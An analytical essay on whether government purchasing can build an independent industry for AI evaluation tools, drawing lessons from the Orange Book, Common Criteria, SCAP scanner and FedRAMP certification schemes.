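# Government procurement as a way to build a market for AI evaluation tools

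## What governments can buy, and what would make an evaluation industry viable and independent

Governments increasingly rely on AI systems built by companies. US federal agencies reported about 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, more than double the 2023 figure (Ho, Martin and Tagal, *The Law of Evaluation*, 2026). Before an agency lets such a system screen travellers or sort benefit claims, it needs to know whether the system works and whom it might harm. The seller has an obvious interest in a favourable answer. An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do, how reliably it does it, or what harm it could cause. Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), a network of nine national governments and the European Union, describes evaluators outside the AI companies as crucial to trust in advanced AI.

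Few organisations do AI evaluation work. Government contracts are one way to increase their number, because they could give young evaluation firms enough income to survive until they find other customers. Whether they do depends a good deal on what the government buys and on what terms.

### Tools and services

An evaluation tool is a reusable product for running tests: a question set, a simulated task, a scoring program or the software that runs them. The most familiar kind is the benchmark. *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (Findeis, 2026) defines a benchmark as software that takes an AI model and returns one or more measurements of it, such as its ability to code.

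SWE-bench Verified, a typical example, consists of 500 programming problems from public software projects. For each problem, the model receives a real bug report and the code as it stood before a human programmer fixed the bug, and it must write its own fix. A scoring program then runs two sets of hidden tests, one to check that the bug is gone and the other to check that nothing else has broken. The model solves the problem only if every test passes. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company made the tool in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 candidate problems, three engineers to each, and throw out the faulty ones.

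A score from such a tool is not enough for an agency to decide whether to use the model. An evaluation service supplies the people who decide which tests suit the system, obtain access to it, run the tests, study the failures and write a report. The funder Open Philanthropy similarly reserves the word "evaluation" for the complete process of measurement, of which a benchmark is one part.

An evaluation tool costs a lot to make but little to sell again, whereas an evaluation service costs nearly as much the tenth time as the first. The computing alone can be expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites an exercise in which 242 test runs of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, cost $46,000. The report that a service produces also goes out of date quickly. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for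 Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that a finding should apply only to the version and setting that the evaluator tested. An agency that bought a report must pay for a new one when the model changes, whereas an agency with rights to a tool can run it again.

### Four ways to create demand

The most direct option is for a government to buy evaluations for its own use. An agency pays an outside evaluator to test a system the agency uses or is about to buy. The contract determines who owns what, but usually the agency gets the report and the evaluator keeps its test questions and software.

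A government can also pay a firm to develop a new tool. It covers some or all of the research costs, and the firm commonly keeps ownership of the tool while the government gets a right to use it. The US programme of small-business research awards (SBIR) and the European method called pre-commercial procurement both work roughly this way, in phases. A firm that owns the tool can sell it elsewhere, but it may finish the contract before anyone has agreed to buy the tool.

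Governments can also require sellers of AI to obtain evaluations, either by law or as a condition of purchase. The seller then pays for the evaluation and owns the report, unless the rule requires it to hand the report over. Illinois passed a law of this type in July 2026, which requires the largest AI developers to undergo yearly audits by outside auditors from 2028. California's law of September 2026 lets the state recognise qualified evaluators, which may help them win business, but as Kalkar and colleagues point out, it does not require any developer to hire one.

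Finally, a government can build the tests itself, using public money and owning both the tools and the results. In 2026 the US government's purchasing agency, GSA, and its AI testing centre, CAISI, announced a joint effort to develop ways of testing AI systems before federal staff use them. This work gives the government expertise that it also needs to judge outside evaluators. But it gives private firms no revenue, and a good free tool from the government may take away their customers.

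### When a tool pays for itself

A tool is viable if it earns enough during its useful life to cover the costs of building and updating it. An industry is viable if several firms can recover these costs and then build their next tool.

Suppose a tool costs 1.5 million euros to build and 0.5 million a year to keep current, and is useful for two years. Suppose also that a government pays 1 million in total. The tool must earn 1.5 + (2 × 0.5) = 2.5 million to cover its costs.

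If the government demands exclusive use, the firm loses 1.5 million. Even without maintaining the tool, it would lose 0.5 million, because construction alone costs more than the government pays. To avoid a loss, the firm must refuse the contract, raise the price to 2.5 million or find a subsidy. If the government instead lets the firm sell to others, fifteen customers paying 100,000 each would bring in the missing 1.5 million, so the firm would break even before selling costs and the government would get the use of a 2.5 million tool for 1 million.

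The firm's profit depends heavily on how long the tool lasts. Suppose all sixteen customers spread their payments evenly, so the firm receives 1.25 million a year. If the tool becomes useless after one year, the firm has spent 2 million and earned 1.25 million, a loss of 750,000. If the tool lasts three years and the customers keep paying at the same rate, the firm spends 3 million and earns 3.75 million, a profit of 750,000.

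Two years is a reasonable guess for how long a test of the most capable models stays useful. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks for saturation, the point at which the best models' scores are too close together for the benchmark to tell them apart. It found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60, and in 42.9% of those less than two years old. This overstates the problem for some buyers, since an agency that only wants to know whether a model meets a minimum standard can keep using a saturated test.

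Other failures leave a tool useless to everybody. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, eighteen months after publishing it. It had audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the faults were tests that rejected correct answers. Models from several companies could also recite the original human fixes, which suggests they had seen the answers in training. OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* attributes to Scale AI. The best models' scores on its public portion rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

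The assumed building cost is also within the range of real examples, although the evidence is rough. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of the expert-written tasks in GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional work, at $500,000 or more, with low to medium confidence. *EternalMath* (2026) notes that Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, needed a $500,000 prize pool and nearly 1,000 expert contributors. One speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* mentions millions of dollars for the most demanding benchmarks. Machine-written questions could lower these costs. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* reports generating tasks for 43 occupations for under $1,000, but says GDPval may still be the better test because of the quality of its data. If cheap questions become good enough, firms will need less public money to get started.

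Exclusive use can make sense when a government wants a held-out test, one that stays secret so that developers cannot train their models on it. Each additional customer with a copy of the questions increases the risk of a leak. A firm can avoid much of this risk by keeping the questions on its own computers and selling test runs, which turns the tool into a service. Secrecy may also prolong a test's usefulness less than expected. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks saturated about as much as public ones, although only four of the 60 they studied were private, too few to be conclusive.

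### Who chooses, who pays and who publishes

An evaluator is independent when its selection, pay and freedom to publish its findings do not depend on the party whose system it tests. It can be independent in one of these respects but not in another.

According to Kalkar and colleagues, developers largely control all three for the most advanced models. Letting them choose carries a risk already seen in finance. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first did not give them the top rating, so the agencies had good reason to be generous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) asks for standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

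Financial independence is harder to secure, because the same few organisations work for both AI developers and governments. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists among the research group's clients OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models it tests, and the European Union's AI Office. The list does not prove bias, and publishing it is a safeguard, but it suggests that few evaluators have relied on public money alone.

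Control over publication can undermine an evaluation's independence even when the seller neither chooses nor pays the evaluator. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to that of their own employees, and Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing the findings arose almost at once. A public buyer does not automatically solve this problem. An agency that chooses and pays the evaluator removes the seller's influence over those decisions, but it may have staked its own reputation on the system and prefer to withhold an unfavorable report.

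All three questions also depend on access to the model and to the computers that run it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government institutes. Evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the money, computing and model access never achieved more than partial independence. In one exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no record shows Kenya running a model itself. A government that wants independent results may therefore have to secure access for its evaluator as well as pay the fee.

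### Lock-in, capture and checklists

Supplier lock-in, one of two problems that writers on procurement and innovation call "lock-in", occurs when data, formats, rights or habit make it very costly for a buyer to change supplier. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer to get data out of its algorithmic system and could not give state auditors complete or timely records. Evaluation tools carry a version of this risk. An agency that has scored every system for years on one firm's private questions can't compare new results with past ones after it switches to another firm.

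Programme lock-in affects the seller, a firm that keeps winning awards from the same funding programme without ever reaching other customers. Open formats and rights to the data, the usual remedies for supplier lock-in, do not help because the government may already be free to drop the firm. The firm lacks a product that anyone outside the programme wants.

Vendor capture occurs when suppliers come to shape the requirements or judgements of the body that buys from them or oversees them. This can happen without corruption. The US Treasury has more than 100,000 staff and, according to Ho and colleagues, fewer than five full-time evaluation specialists. A department with so few specialists will probably have to ask its suppliers what to test. Dependence on the customer is the reverse problem, in which a supplier yields to its customer.

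A checklist tool is meant to show compliance with listed requirements, whether or not these capture the risk that matters. Ho and colleagues give an example of such a list. US border officials use a predictive system to identify travellers and cargo as possible threats, and their performance report for it covered measures such as uptime, the number of shipments examined and the value of narcotics seized. The system beat its target on every measure, but none of them covered its accuracy or how often it flagged innocent people.

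A list of things to test for can be useful. Burtell and Toner (2024), in *For Government Use of AI, What Gets Measured Gets Managed*, compare AI with drinking water, for which the US environmental regulator keeps a long list of contaminants, with a detection method and an acceptable concentration for each. That list works because it is based on decades of research. AI testing has no comparable foundation yet, so a purchaser who writes a list too early may get tools that measure the listed items well but miss important ones that were left off.

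### Government as first customer

One economic argument for public purchasing is that a government can be the first buyer of a new tool when other buyers would rather wait until someone else has taken the risk of trying it. The purchase gives the firm income when it most needs it, and the government's complaints as a demanding user improve the product.

An early public contract can also signal quality. Most customers cannot easily judge whether an evaluation tool is good, so they may reasonably take an agency's continued use of it as evidence that it is. But the signal is only as reliable as the agency's own checks. Even OpenAI, which has far more expertise than most agencies, stood by its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro for five months.

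The argument from missing private demand seems the strongest of the three. Ho and colleagues describe a law school whose proposed licence for an AI product forbade any "test or review" of it. The clause was removed only after last-minute negotiation. They also note that technology companies routinely run experiments on details as small as the colour of a button. Companies evidently pay for evaluation when the results improve their own products, but they have much less reason to pay for tests that might embarrass them or that mainly protect other people, such as a claimant whom a faulty system would wrongly refuse. A published report also helps many buyers who contributed nothing to it. These are standard grounds for public funding. Governments also need evaluation tools to apply their own rules. Burtell and Toner argued that conditions requiring "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI mean little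 until agencies have some way of measuring those qualities.

An evaluation firm may come to depend too heavily on the government. In the example above, the government provides 40% of the firm's income. Without that 1 million euros, the firm would need twenty-five other customers instead of fifteen. If the government cancels after the first year, having paid half, the firm is 500,000 euros short and must find five more customers. This dependence gives the firm a strong incentive to build whatever the agency lists and to be lenient towards a system the agency has already chosen. It also exposes the firm to changes of government. GSA's Office of Evaluation Sciences completed more than 120 evaluations of public programmes from 2015 onwards, but it no longer exists under the second Trump administration. Although that was a public office, a company with one public customer would be no safer.

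## Computer security evaluation in the United States: from government testing to commercial laboratories

In the early 1970s the US military wanted computers that could hold classified information while people without a security clearance used the same machine, but no company sold one. The government first paid contractors to build such systems, then graded commercial products itself, and from the late 1990s relied on private laboratories to grade them. To get computer companies to take part, it told its agencies to buy products that had passed.

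### The Orange Book

*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) dates the idea of grading commercial products to the late 1970s. Steve Walker, a Defense Department official, wanted criteria that ordinary computer companies could meet with products they sold to everyone. The companies disliked this less than building machines to government specifications. In 1981 the department set up an evaluation centre inside the National Security Agency (NSA), and in August 1983 it published the criteria, known as the Orange Book. *Trusted Product Evaluation*, the National Computer Security Center's guide for vendors, states that the centre aimed to make trusted products widely available to any organisation that wanted to protect its data, not only the military.

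The Orange Book had seven classes. Class D meant minimal protection. C1 and C2 required "discretionary" controls, under which users decide who else may read their files, and C2 also required, among other things, a record of who did what. From B1 upwards, a system also had to enforce "mandatory" controls. It labelled each file with a classification and stopped programs from copying secret material to where users with a lower clearance could read it, whatever the file's owner wanted. B2 and B3 required a more rigorous design, and A1, the top class, required formal verification of that design.

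Government staff and researchers from federally funded centres did the evaluations, and vendors could not choose an easier evaluator. But the evaluators' independence did not make their demands clear or useful. An early draft of the criteria named example products for each class, including IBM's RACF as a candidate for C2. The centre removed the examples before publication, and in 1984 it put RACF in C1, apparently because RACF did not ensure that new files contained no data from deleted ones. Vendors and evaluators then argued for years about what the criteria covered. In 1988 one evaluator defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

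Paperwork slowed the evaluations further. By the mid-1980s evaluators wanted detailed design documents even for C2 products, for which the Orange Book required little design documentation. Many companies had no such documents, or had ones that no longer matched the product. They hired people to write the documents for the evaluators, but their own programmers did not use them. A grade also applied to only one version of a product, so a vendor that released a new version needed another evaluation.

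### "C2 by '92"

The centre's staff expected vendors to start at C2, move quickly to B1 and then build the B2 to A1 systems that the military needed. By 1990 vendors had completed twelve C2 evaluations, but only three products had reached B1 and only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or above. According to Lipner, this was mainly because few customers wanted the higher classes, even within government. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system in 1990 because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 operating system for the personal computer and then gave it to a consulting firm.

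The centre responded by lowering its target. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national-security information to use C2 systems, and the centre adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". Vendors submitted their standard operating systems for C2 evaluation, and it became hard for an agency to buy a commercial operating system that had not passed. Lipner's yearly counts add up to 20 completed evaluations from 1984 to 1990 and 56 from 1991 to 1998. The busiest year was 1994, two years after the target date, with 17 evaluations. These counts include repeat evaluations of new versions, so they overstate the number of distinct products evaluated.

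The purchasing rule thus produced systems in the class it named, C2, but vendors started no new ones for B2 or above. Commercial customers did not want mandatory controls, and in a naval experiment, an email system built around them was almost unusable. The C2 features became common in ordinary software, but Lipner, who had reviewed drafts of the Orange Book, leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway. Lipner concludes that the book's costs probably outweighed its benefits and that the government was too small a customer to change how companies built their products.

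### The Common Criteria and the commercial laboratories

The centre accepted only US vendors, and European countries set up their own schemes, so a company that sold in both the United States and Europe needed two evaluations. In October 1998 the United States, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom agreed to recognise each other's certificates under a shared standard, the Common Criteria. The NSA and the standards agency NIST had already formed the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) to run the American side. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by the audit office of Congress, lists five founding goals for NIAP, one of which was to help a commercial security testing industry grow in the United States.

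An evaluation under the Common Criteria begins with a document called a security target, in which the vendor lists the security functions it claims for its product and describes the setting where the product will run. The vendor may also claim that the product meets a protection profile, a general set of security requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls. An agency can write a profile to tell vendors what it needs, but in 2006 a vendor could skip the profile and have its product judged only against its own claims.

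The vendor also chose an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7, which set how closely the laboratory would examine the product. At level 1, the laboratory tested the product against its specification and read the user guidance. Level 4 added an examination of the design and a search for obvious weaknesses, and level 7 required a formal design and complete independent confirmation of the vendor's test results. The level reflected the effort put into the evaluation, not the strength of the product, so a firewall with modest claims could receive a high level. Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) listed 186 evaluated products, of which 176 were at levels 2 to 4 and only five were higher.

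A laboratory must first be accredited, which means formally recognized as competent to do this kind of test. NIST checks its documents, inspects its premises and has it carry out a trial evaluation for a real vendor under NIAP's supervision. NIST's *Common Criteria Testing LAP* also requires each laboratory to complete a commercial evaluation every year, and NIAP gives it points for problems in the work. A laboratory therefore needs at least one vendor to hire it each year to stay in business.

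The vendor picks the laboratory, negotiates the price and pays. NIAP experts called validators then check the laboratory's work. If they are satisfied, NIAP issues a certificate, publishes a short validation report and adds the product to a public list. In 2006 the laboratory's full evaluation report stayed confidential. Vendors thus took over choosing and paying the evaluator from the government, which could still refuse to certify the product.

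### The 2002 purchasing rule and the GAO review

A federal policy that took effect on July 1, 2002 created demand for evaluated products. It required agencies to choose them when buying commercial security products for national-security systems, such as those that hold classified information or control weapons. The policy exempted earlier purchases and allowed case-by-case delays where no suitable evaluated product existed. NIAP's list of evaluated products grew from about 20 in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006, when another 142 were under evaluation.

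Evaluations were slow and expensive. GAO found that vendors needed about six months on average to prepare the documents before testing. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, *Common Criteria Evaluations*, put a level 2 evaluation at $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months, and a level 4 evaluation at $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years. Jackson (2007), in *The Common Criteria*, reports studies in which a typical evaluation took two years and cost $250,000. Software companies release new versions more often than every two years. Of the 18 agencies in GAO's survey that had bought evaluated products, ten complained that the listed versions were out of date, and seven could not find the products they needed on the list.

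The government's own staff was the scarcest resource. NIAP lost about ten validators in 2005 and needed one to two years to train each replacement, while five to seven new products entered evaluation every month. Private laboratories could use vendors' fees to hire more people, but NIAP needed more experts of its own to check the extra work.

Fifteen of the 18 agencies told GAO that evaluated products had helped them, and 11 said that the evaluations had informed their purchasing decisions. NIAP officials said that nearly every evaluation uncovered software flaws and led to two or three fixes on average. All four vendors that GAO asked about flaws said that evaluators had found some in their products or documents, and six of seven vendors said that evaluation had improved how they developed software.

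Nobody could show that evaluation made products harder to attack. NIAP had not collected data on flaws and fixes, partly because laboratories had signed confidentiality agreements with vendors. Vendors could also respond to a flaw by removing the faulty feature from the evaluation, though customers might still use it. GAO recommended that NIAP consider measuring its results, and the Defense Department agreed. atsec (2006), an accredited laboratory with an obvious interest in the scheme, replied that the problems GAO described could be eased and that its own evaluations already dealt with some of them. Independent researchers had begun publishing security holes in commercial software in the late 1990s, and Lipner reports that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others.

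Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, went further, telling Route Fifty that the laboratories were only "testing the paperwork". That was an exaggeration, since even level 1 included independent testing against a specification. But Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that even the highest levels did not require anyone to search the program code for bugs. Shapiro thought a buyer could trust the specification but not the software written to meet it.

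### Shopping for an evaluator

In *Thinking inside the box*, the Cambridge researchers Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) blamed the way vendors hire laboratories. They argued that a vendor will choose the laboratory that offers the easiest evaluation at the lowest price, and that laboratories therefore compete by being lenient. National authorities license the laboratories and could punish careless ones, but the researchers knew of no authority that had withdrawn a licence. They suspected that the authorities feared undermining confidence in the scheme or driving the work abroad.

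Their example was the terminal on which British shoppers enter their PINs. They bought two widely used models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, for under $20 each. Both had passed an evaluation set by Visa. One way to meet its standard was to show that fitting a device to steal PINs would take more than ten hours or cost more than $25,000. The Ingenico had also passed an evaluation against a Common Criteria protection profile written for APACS, the British banks' trade association.

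Both terminals protected the banks' secret keys fairly well, but the card details and the PIN travelled unencrypted between the customer's card and the terminal. On the Ingenico, the researchers reached this connection by pushing a bent paperclip through a hole inside a compartment for optional extra cards. On the Dione, they drilled a 0.8-millimetre hole in the back and inserted a needle. Neither attack set off the tamper alarm. A thief with the card details and the PIN could make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash in a country whose cash machines did not yet read chips. The researchers repeated the attack on a working terminal in a London shop, with the consent of the owner and of the journalist whose card they used.

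When the researchers asked how the Ingenico terminal had passed, GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that oversaw the scheme in the UK, said it had been "evaluated" under the Common Criteria but never "certified". No government body had checked the laboratory's work. APACS itself had approved the terminal based on a secret report, and it would not name the laboratory. It said that the attack was harder than the researchers claimed and that criminals had simpler methods. According to the University of Cambridge project page, none of the terminals was to be withdrawn.

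The case is strong evidence of a bad evaluation, but weaker evidence that vendors shop for lenient laboratories. Because the laboratory is unknown, outsiders cannot tell whether Ingenico had approached a stricter one first. The researchers also doubted that any small, cheap terminal could meet the requirements. If they were right, a strict laboratory would have had to fail every such terminal, and only lenient laboratories could have kept their customers. Shapiro gave more direct testimony, telling Route Fifty that vendors were "walking down the street to a second evaluator" when the first refused their requests. Shapiro said that people had observed this happening, but the article names no company. Experiments in other industries have tested more directly whether auditors report differently when the firm they inspect no longer pays them.

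GCHQ reasonably answered that in a full certification a government body supervises each evaluation and so prevents a race to the bottom. NIAP's validators do the same job in the United States. The Ingenico had not gone through that check. Even Shapiro called the scheme sound and objected mainly to its cost and secrecy. Jackson quotes Smith, a defender of the scheme at the firm Secure Computing, who said that evaluations do produce more secure products and that the real question for vendors is value for money. If an evaluation costs too much, Smith argued, the company skips it and nobody benefits. That argument is weaker where a purchasing rule makes evaluation compulsory.

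Drimer and colleagues wanted licensing authorities to pay $10,000 to anyone who found a flaw in a product their laboratories had evaluated at level 3, and $100,000 for a flaw in one evaluated at level 4. The payments would give the authorities a reason to discipline careless laboratories.

### Narrower profiles

From about 2005, some of the national schemes began to doubt that detailed examinations of whole products were worth the effort. They eventually moved to narrow protection profiles (PPs), which specify particular security features and the tests each must pass. In 2014 NIAP announced that broad evaluation of operating systems, the original purpose of the Orange Book, did not improve security enough to justify its cost. The certificate for a product that NIAP (2026) approved in July has "PP Compliant" where an assurance level used to appear.

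Fixed tests leave a laboratory less room to be lenient, and they let a buyer compare two products directly. But they also make it more important who chooses the profile. The Defense Department's inspector general investigated one such choice after attackers exploited products from the software company Ivanti. Ivanti Connect Secure is a virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff reach an office network over the internet. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2025) found that Ivanti had chosen the profile for general network devices instead of the one for VPNs. The product's main function therefore went untested, and NIAP's list did not make this clear to buyers. The rules allowed Ivanti's choice, but it was unusual. More than 97% of the VPNs on the list had been tested against a VPN profile.

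The timing was also bad. The laboratory searched for publicly known flaws in October 2023 and finished its report in December. On January 10, 2024, Ivanti disclosed two serious flaws, and attackers soon exploited them widely. The laboratory did some retesting on February 6. Two days later Ivanti disclosed another flaw, the fifth in a month, and on February 23 NIAP certified the product without knowing about that flaw. The inspectors alerted NIAP in May 2024, but at the end of July 2025 the product was still on the list. NSA officials said they had no policy for removing it, although NIAP's own manual provided for withdrawing a certificate.

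NIAP has since closed several of these gaps. A vendor must now choose a profile that covers the product's core function, and laboratories must check the warnings issued by the government's cybersecurity agency. NIAP can also remove a product that a government directive has banned, and it promised to show tested and untested features separately on its list by February 2026. The inspectors were not fully satisfied, because NIAP had removed the versions it certified in 2024 but kept newer ones it approved in June 2025.

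The scheme is otherwise doing well. In 2025 it had nine approved US laboratories, and 35 countries belonged to the recognition arrangement. NIAP was moving its profiles to the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria, according to ICMC's *NIAP Update* (2026), a conference programme. sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a public database, lists nearly 7,000 certification records from all the national schemes. These include a US certificate from June 2026 that is valid for two years and French certificates from the same weeks that are valid for five.

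A short-lived certificate suits software that changes quickly, but even two years can be too long. In July 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned on its *Common Criteria* page of a critical flaw in a certified Cisco router and told users to install a newer version. A certificate normally covers only one version, so a customer who follows that advice may be running software that no laboratory has evaluated.

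### The value of a certificate

Government purchasing created a lasting industry of testing laboratories here, though hopes that public demand will do this are rarely met. The industry is small, with ten US laboratories in 2006 and nine in 2025, and it still depends on the purchasing rule. Wesley Higaki, who ran product certification at the security company Symantec, said in 2007 that "we're just going through the motions". A company with that attitude would probably stop paying for certification if agencies no longer required it. The government still went on to use much the same arrangement for cloud services, where private assessors also work for the company they assess.

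Agencies do not hire laboratories, so they are not locked in to any of them. Vendors can change laboratories easily, which keeps prices down but also lets them shop for a lenient one. There is little sign that vendors captured NIAP itself, and Higaki complained that industry had lost influence after the NSA took over from NIST in 2002. Vendors had more control over individual evaluations, because they chose the laboratory, the features to be tested and, until 2025, a profile that could leave out the product's main function.

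A certificate gives an agency useful evidence that a product performs certain functions as claimed, and the evaluation has probably led the vendor to fix a few flaws, but the certificate is poor evidence that the product will withstand an attack. It is worth much more to the vendor, because it lets the vendor sell to the national-security market. An easy evaluation gives the same access to that market as a demanding one, so vendors have little commercial reason to pay for the demanding one.

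## Security scanners and cloud assessors built around federal checklists

A Common Criteria evaluation takes months of expert work on one version of one product. Checking a product against a written list is much quicker. Since 2007 the US government has told agencies to rely on such lists, which has created demand for two kinds of checking. Software companies sell scanners that check the security settings of office computers, and private firms assess cloud services (computing that a company provides over the internet from its own data centres) under a federal approval scheme called FedRAMP.

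### The standard desktop

Windows has hundreds of settings that affect security, such as minimum password length and who may install software. In 2007 the White House budget office (OMB) directed agencies that used Windows XP or planned to move to Vista to adopt one standard set by February 1, 2008, instead of choosing their own (Johnson, 2007, *Implementation of Commonly Accepted Security Configurations for Windows Operating Systems*). *Establishment of Windows XP and VISTA Virtual Machine* (Evans, 2007) repeated the deadline. According to GAO's *Information Security* (2010), the settings grew out of work by the Air Force with the NSA, NIST and other bodies. NIST released the first full version, with 674 settings, in June 2008, four months after the deadline.

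No one could check 674 settings by hand on tens of thousands of computers, so NIST developed the Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP), a set of standard formats for checklists that any suitable scanner can read. OMB required agencies to monitor their computers with a NIST-validated scanner, and required technology suppliers to use one to certify that their products did not alter the settings. Scanner companies therefore had two groups of customers who needed a validated product.

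### From a written rule to a pass or fail

One of the 674 settings is the minimum password length. Suppose the list requires 12 characters and a computer accepts eight. SCAP splits the rule into linked pieces. A format called CCE gives the setting an ID number so that all scanners refer to it the same way. XCCDF, the checklist language, contains the written rule and the required value, 12. OVAL, a language for writing tests, contains the instructions for finding the setting in Windows and comparing it with that value.

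The agency downloads the finished checklist from NIST, loads it into its scanner and scans its computers. On the field office's machine, the scanner reads the number 8, compares it with 12 and records a fail. It does the same for the other settings it can read, then adds up the results.

This is cheap and repeatable. In principle, another company's scanner will produce the same result from the same file, so an agency can compare two offices or change supplier without rewriting its checks. But the scanner checks only the required password length, so it would pass a computer with a 12-character minimum even if the user had chosen "Password1234".

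A scanner also grades each setting separately, whereas an attacker can exploit several at once. GAO gave the example of a computer that allows short passwords, lets many users connect over the network and has wireless switched on. Each is a modest risk, but together they make a break-in much easier. Many agencies had no process for judging such combinations.

### The market for validated scanners

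To get a scanner validated, its maker took it to an accredited private laboratory, which tested it and sent the results to NIST. There were three such laboratories when Route Fifty's *NIST lists SCAP-validated tools* (2008) reported on the first scanners, and ten by 2010. In February 2013, NIST's *Security Content Automation Protocol Validated Products* listed 43 products and nine laboratories, including atsec, a Common Criteria laboratory.

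The purchasing rule and the public format attracted a good number of suppliers within six years, but probably created few new firms. Several names on the list, such as "Extensions for Federal Desktops" and "Government Edition", suggest that established software companies had added a federal feature to products they already sold.

The laboratories tested only whether a product used SCAP's features correctly, not whether the 674 settings were the right ones or whether a computer that passed was hard to attack. The validation was a fairly weak check even on the scanners. Agencies told GAO that some validated tools produced errors, could not read certain settings, or marked computers as failing because their settings were stricter than the rule. When NIST corrected a mistake in a checklist, scanners went on using the faulty version until their makers updated them. Agencies were at least able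 to switch scanners, and several had bought or were buying a different one.

The original validations all expired at the end of 2013, and companies have shown less and less interest in renewing them. NIST's *SCAP 1.3 Validated Products and Modules*, last updated in April 2026, lists 18 entries under version 1.2 of the standard, the latest from 2017, and only five under the current version, 1.3. One of the five is the Navy's own scanner, and none records a test on Windows 11, which Microsoft released in 2021.

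Validation has declined more than scanning has. Qualys, Tenable and Rapid7 all had products validated under the earlier version and still sell scanners, but none has one listed under the current version. Their customers evidently buy for reasons other than validation. The government helped spread a useful type of tool, but the official certificate for it is now almost unused.

### High scores and weak security

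In September 2009, 17 of the 24 largest agencies told GAO that they had applied the settings to at least three quarters of their Windows XP computers. Those figures overstated compliance, because every agency had written its own version of the list, leaving out or changing rules that caused trouble. None had applied all 674 settings to all its computers. Of the 23 agencies that gave GAO a list of their exceptions, 21 had relaxed the rule on approved encryption and 11 the rule on password length.

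Some exceptions were sensible because certain settings stopped network printing or blocked legitimate government websites. But agencies did not always examine the risk of each exception. *Treasury's Federal Desktop Core Configuration Deviation Tracking Process Is Inadequate*, a report by the department's inspector general, found that officials counted exceptions every month without evaluating them.

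Independent scans showed that agencies' self-reported scores were unreliable, though agencies did not always overstate their compliance. The Interior Department's inspector general measured average compliance of 68%, which differed from the department's reported figure, and found 323 further exceptions that nobody had properly documented and approved. GSA scanned computers at three other agencies and found that they had implemented more of the policy than they had claimed.

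All these figures measure compliance. There is much less evidence about security itself, and some of it is discouraging. NASA was one of only four agencies that met every requirement GAO tabulated for documenting and approving exceptions, using a validated scanner and writing the settings into contracts. Yet in 2009 GAO reported that three NASA centres had not restricted access sufficiently, encrypted data properly or installed a critical software fix promptly, while the agency was suffering numerous attacks and infections. According to Nextgov's *GAO* (2008), the auditors found steady progress across agencies in 2007 but persistent weaknesses in their security controls.

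The settings may still have helped NASA. Most of the failures were in areas that a desktop checklist doesn't cover, and the agency might have suffered more infections without the settings. Officials at two agencies credited the settings with protecting their computers from recent malicious software. This is plausible because the settings stopped ordinary users from installing programs, but neither OMB nor the agencies had measured whether the settings reduced security risks. The most precise benefit in GAO's report is the $10 million to $15 million a year that one official expected to save by changing the power settings.

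### FedRAMP and the hired assessor

A cloud service is harder to check than a desktop computer, since the buyer does not own the machines and may never see them. In 2010 OMB began telling agencies to move to the cloud where feasible, and in 2011 it created FedRAMP so that agencies would not each have to vet the same service. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes how an approval worked. The cloud company wrote a plan explaining how it met a standard list of security controls. It then hired an accredited assessor, which tested the controls and reported the results. An agency that wanted the service reviewed the report and accepted or refused the remaining risk. The FedRAMP office, which is part of GSA, then reviewed the documents and marked the service as approved, and other agencies could rely on the same work.

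Individual agencies, each acting alone, granted about 70% of first approvals, according to ITIF's *Reforming FedRAMP*, a think tank's guide to the scheme. A board of technology chiefs from three agencies granted the rest.

Sharing reviews worked reasonably well. By April 2023 there were 300 approved services, and the 24 largest agencies had used FedRAMP approvals 1,478 times, up from 926 in July 2019. That is roughly five uses per service. Sharing matters because a first review is expensive for the agency too. Most estimates agencies gave GAO were between $69,000 and $400,000.

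Companies paid more, and eight of them gave GAO estimates ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million. The higher figures often included the cost of rebuilding the service to meet federal rules. One company reported only its assessor's fee, about $367,000. If that fee were typical, the first 300 approvals would have brought assessors about $110 million, before periodic reassessments. One fee is a weak basis for an estimate, but it suggests why private firms want this work, which the government does not pay for directly.

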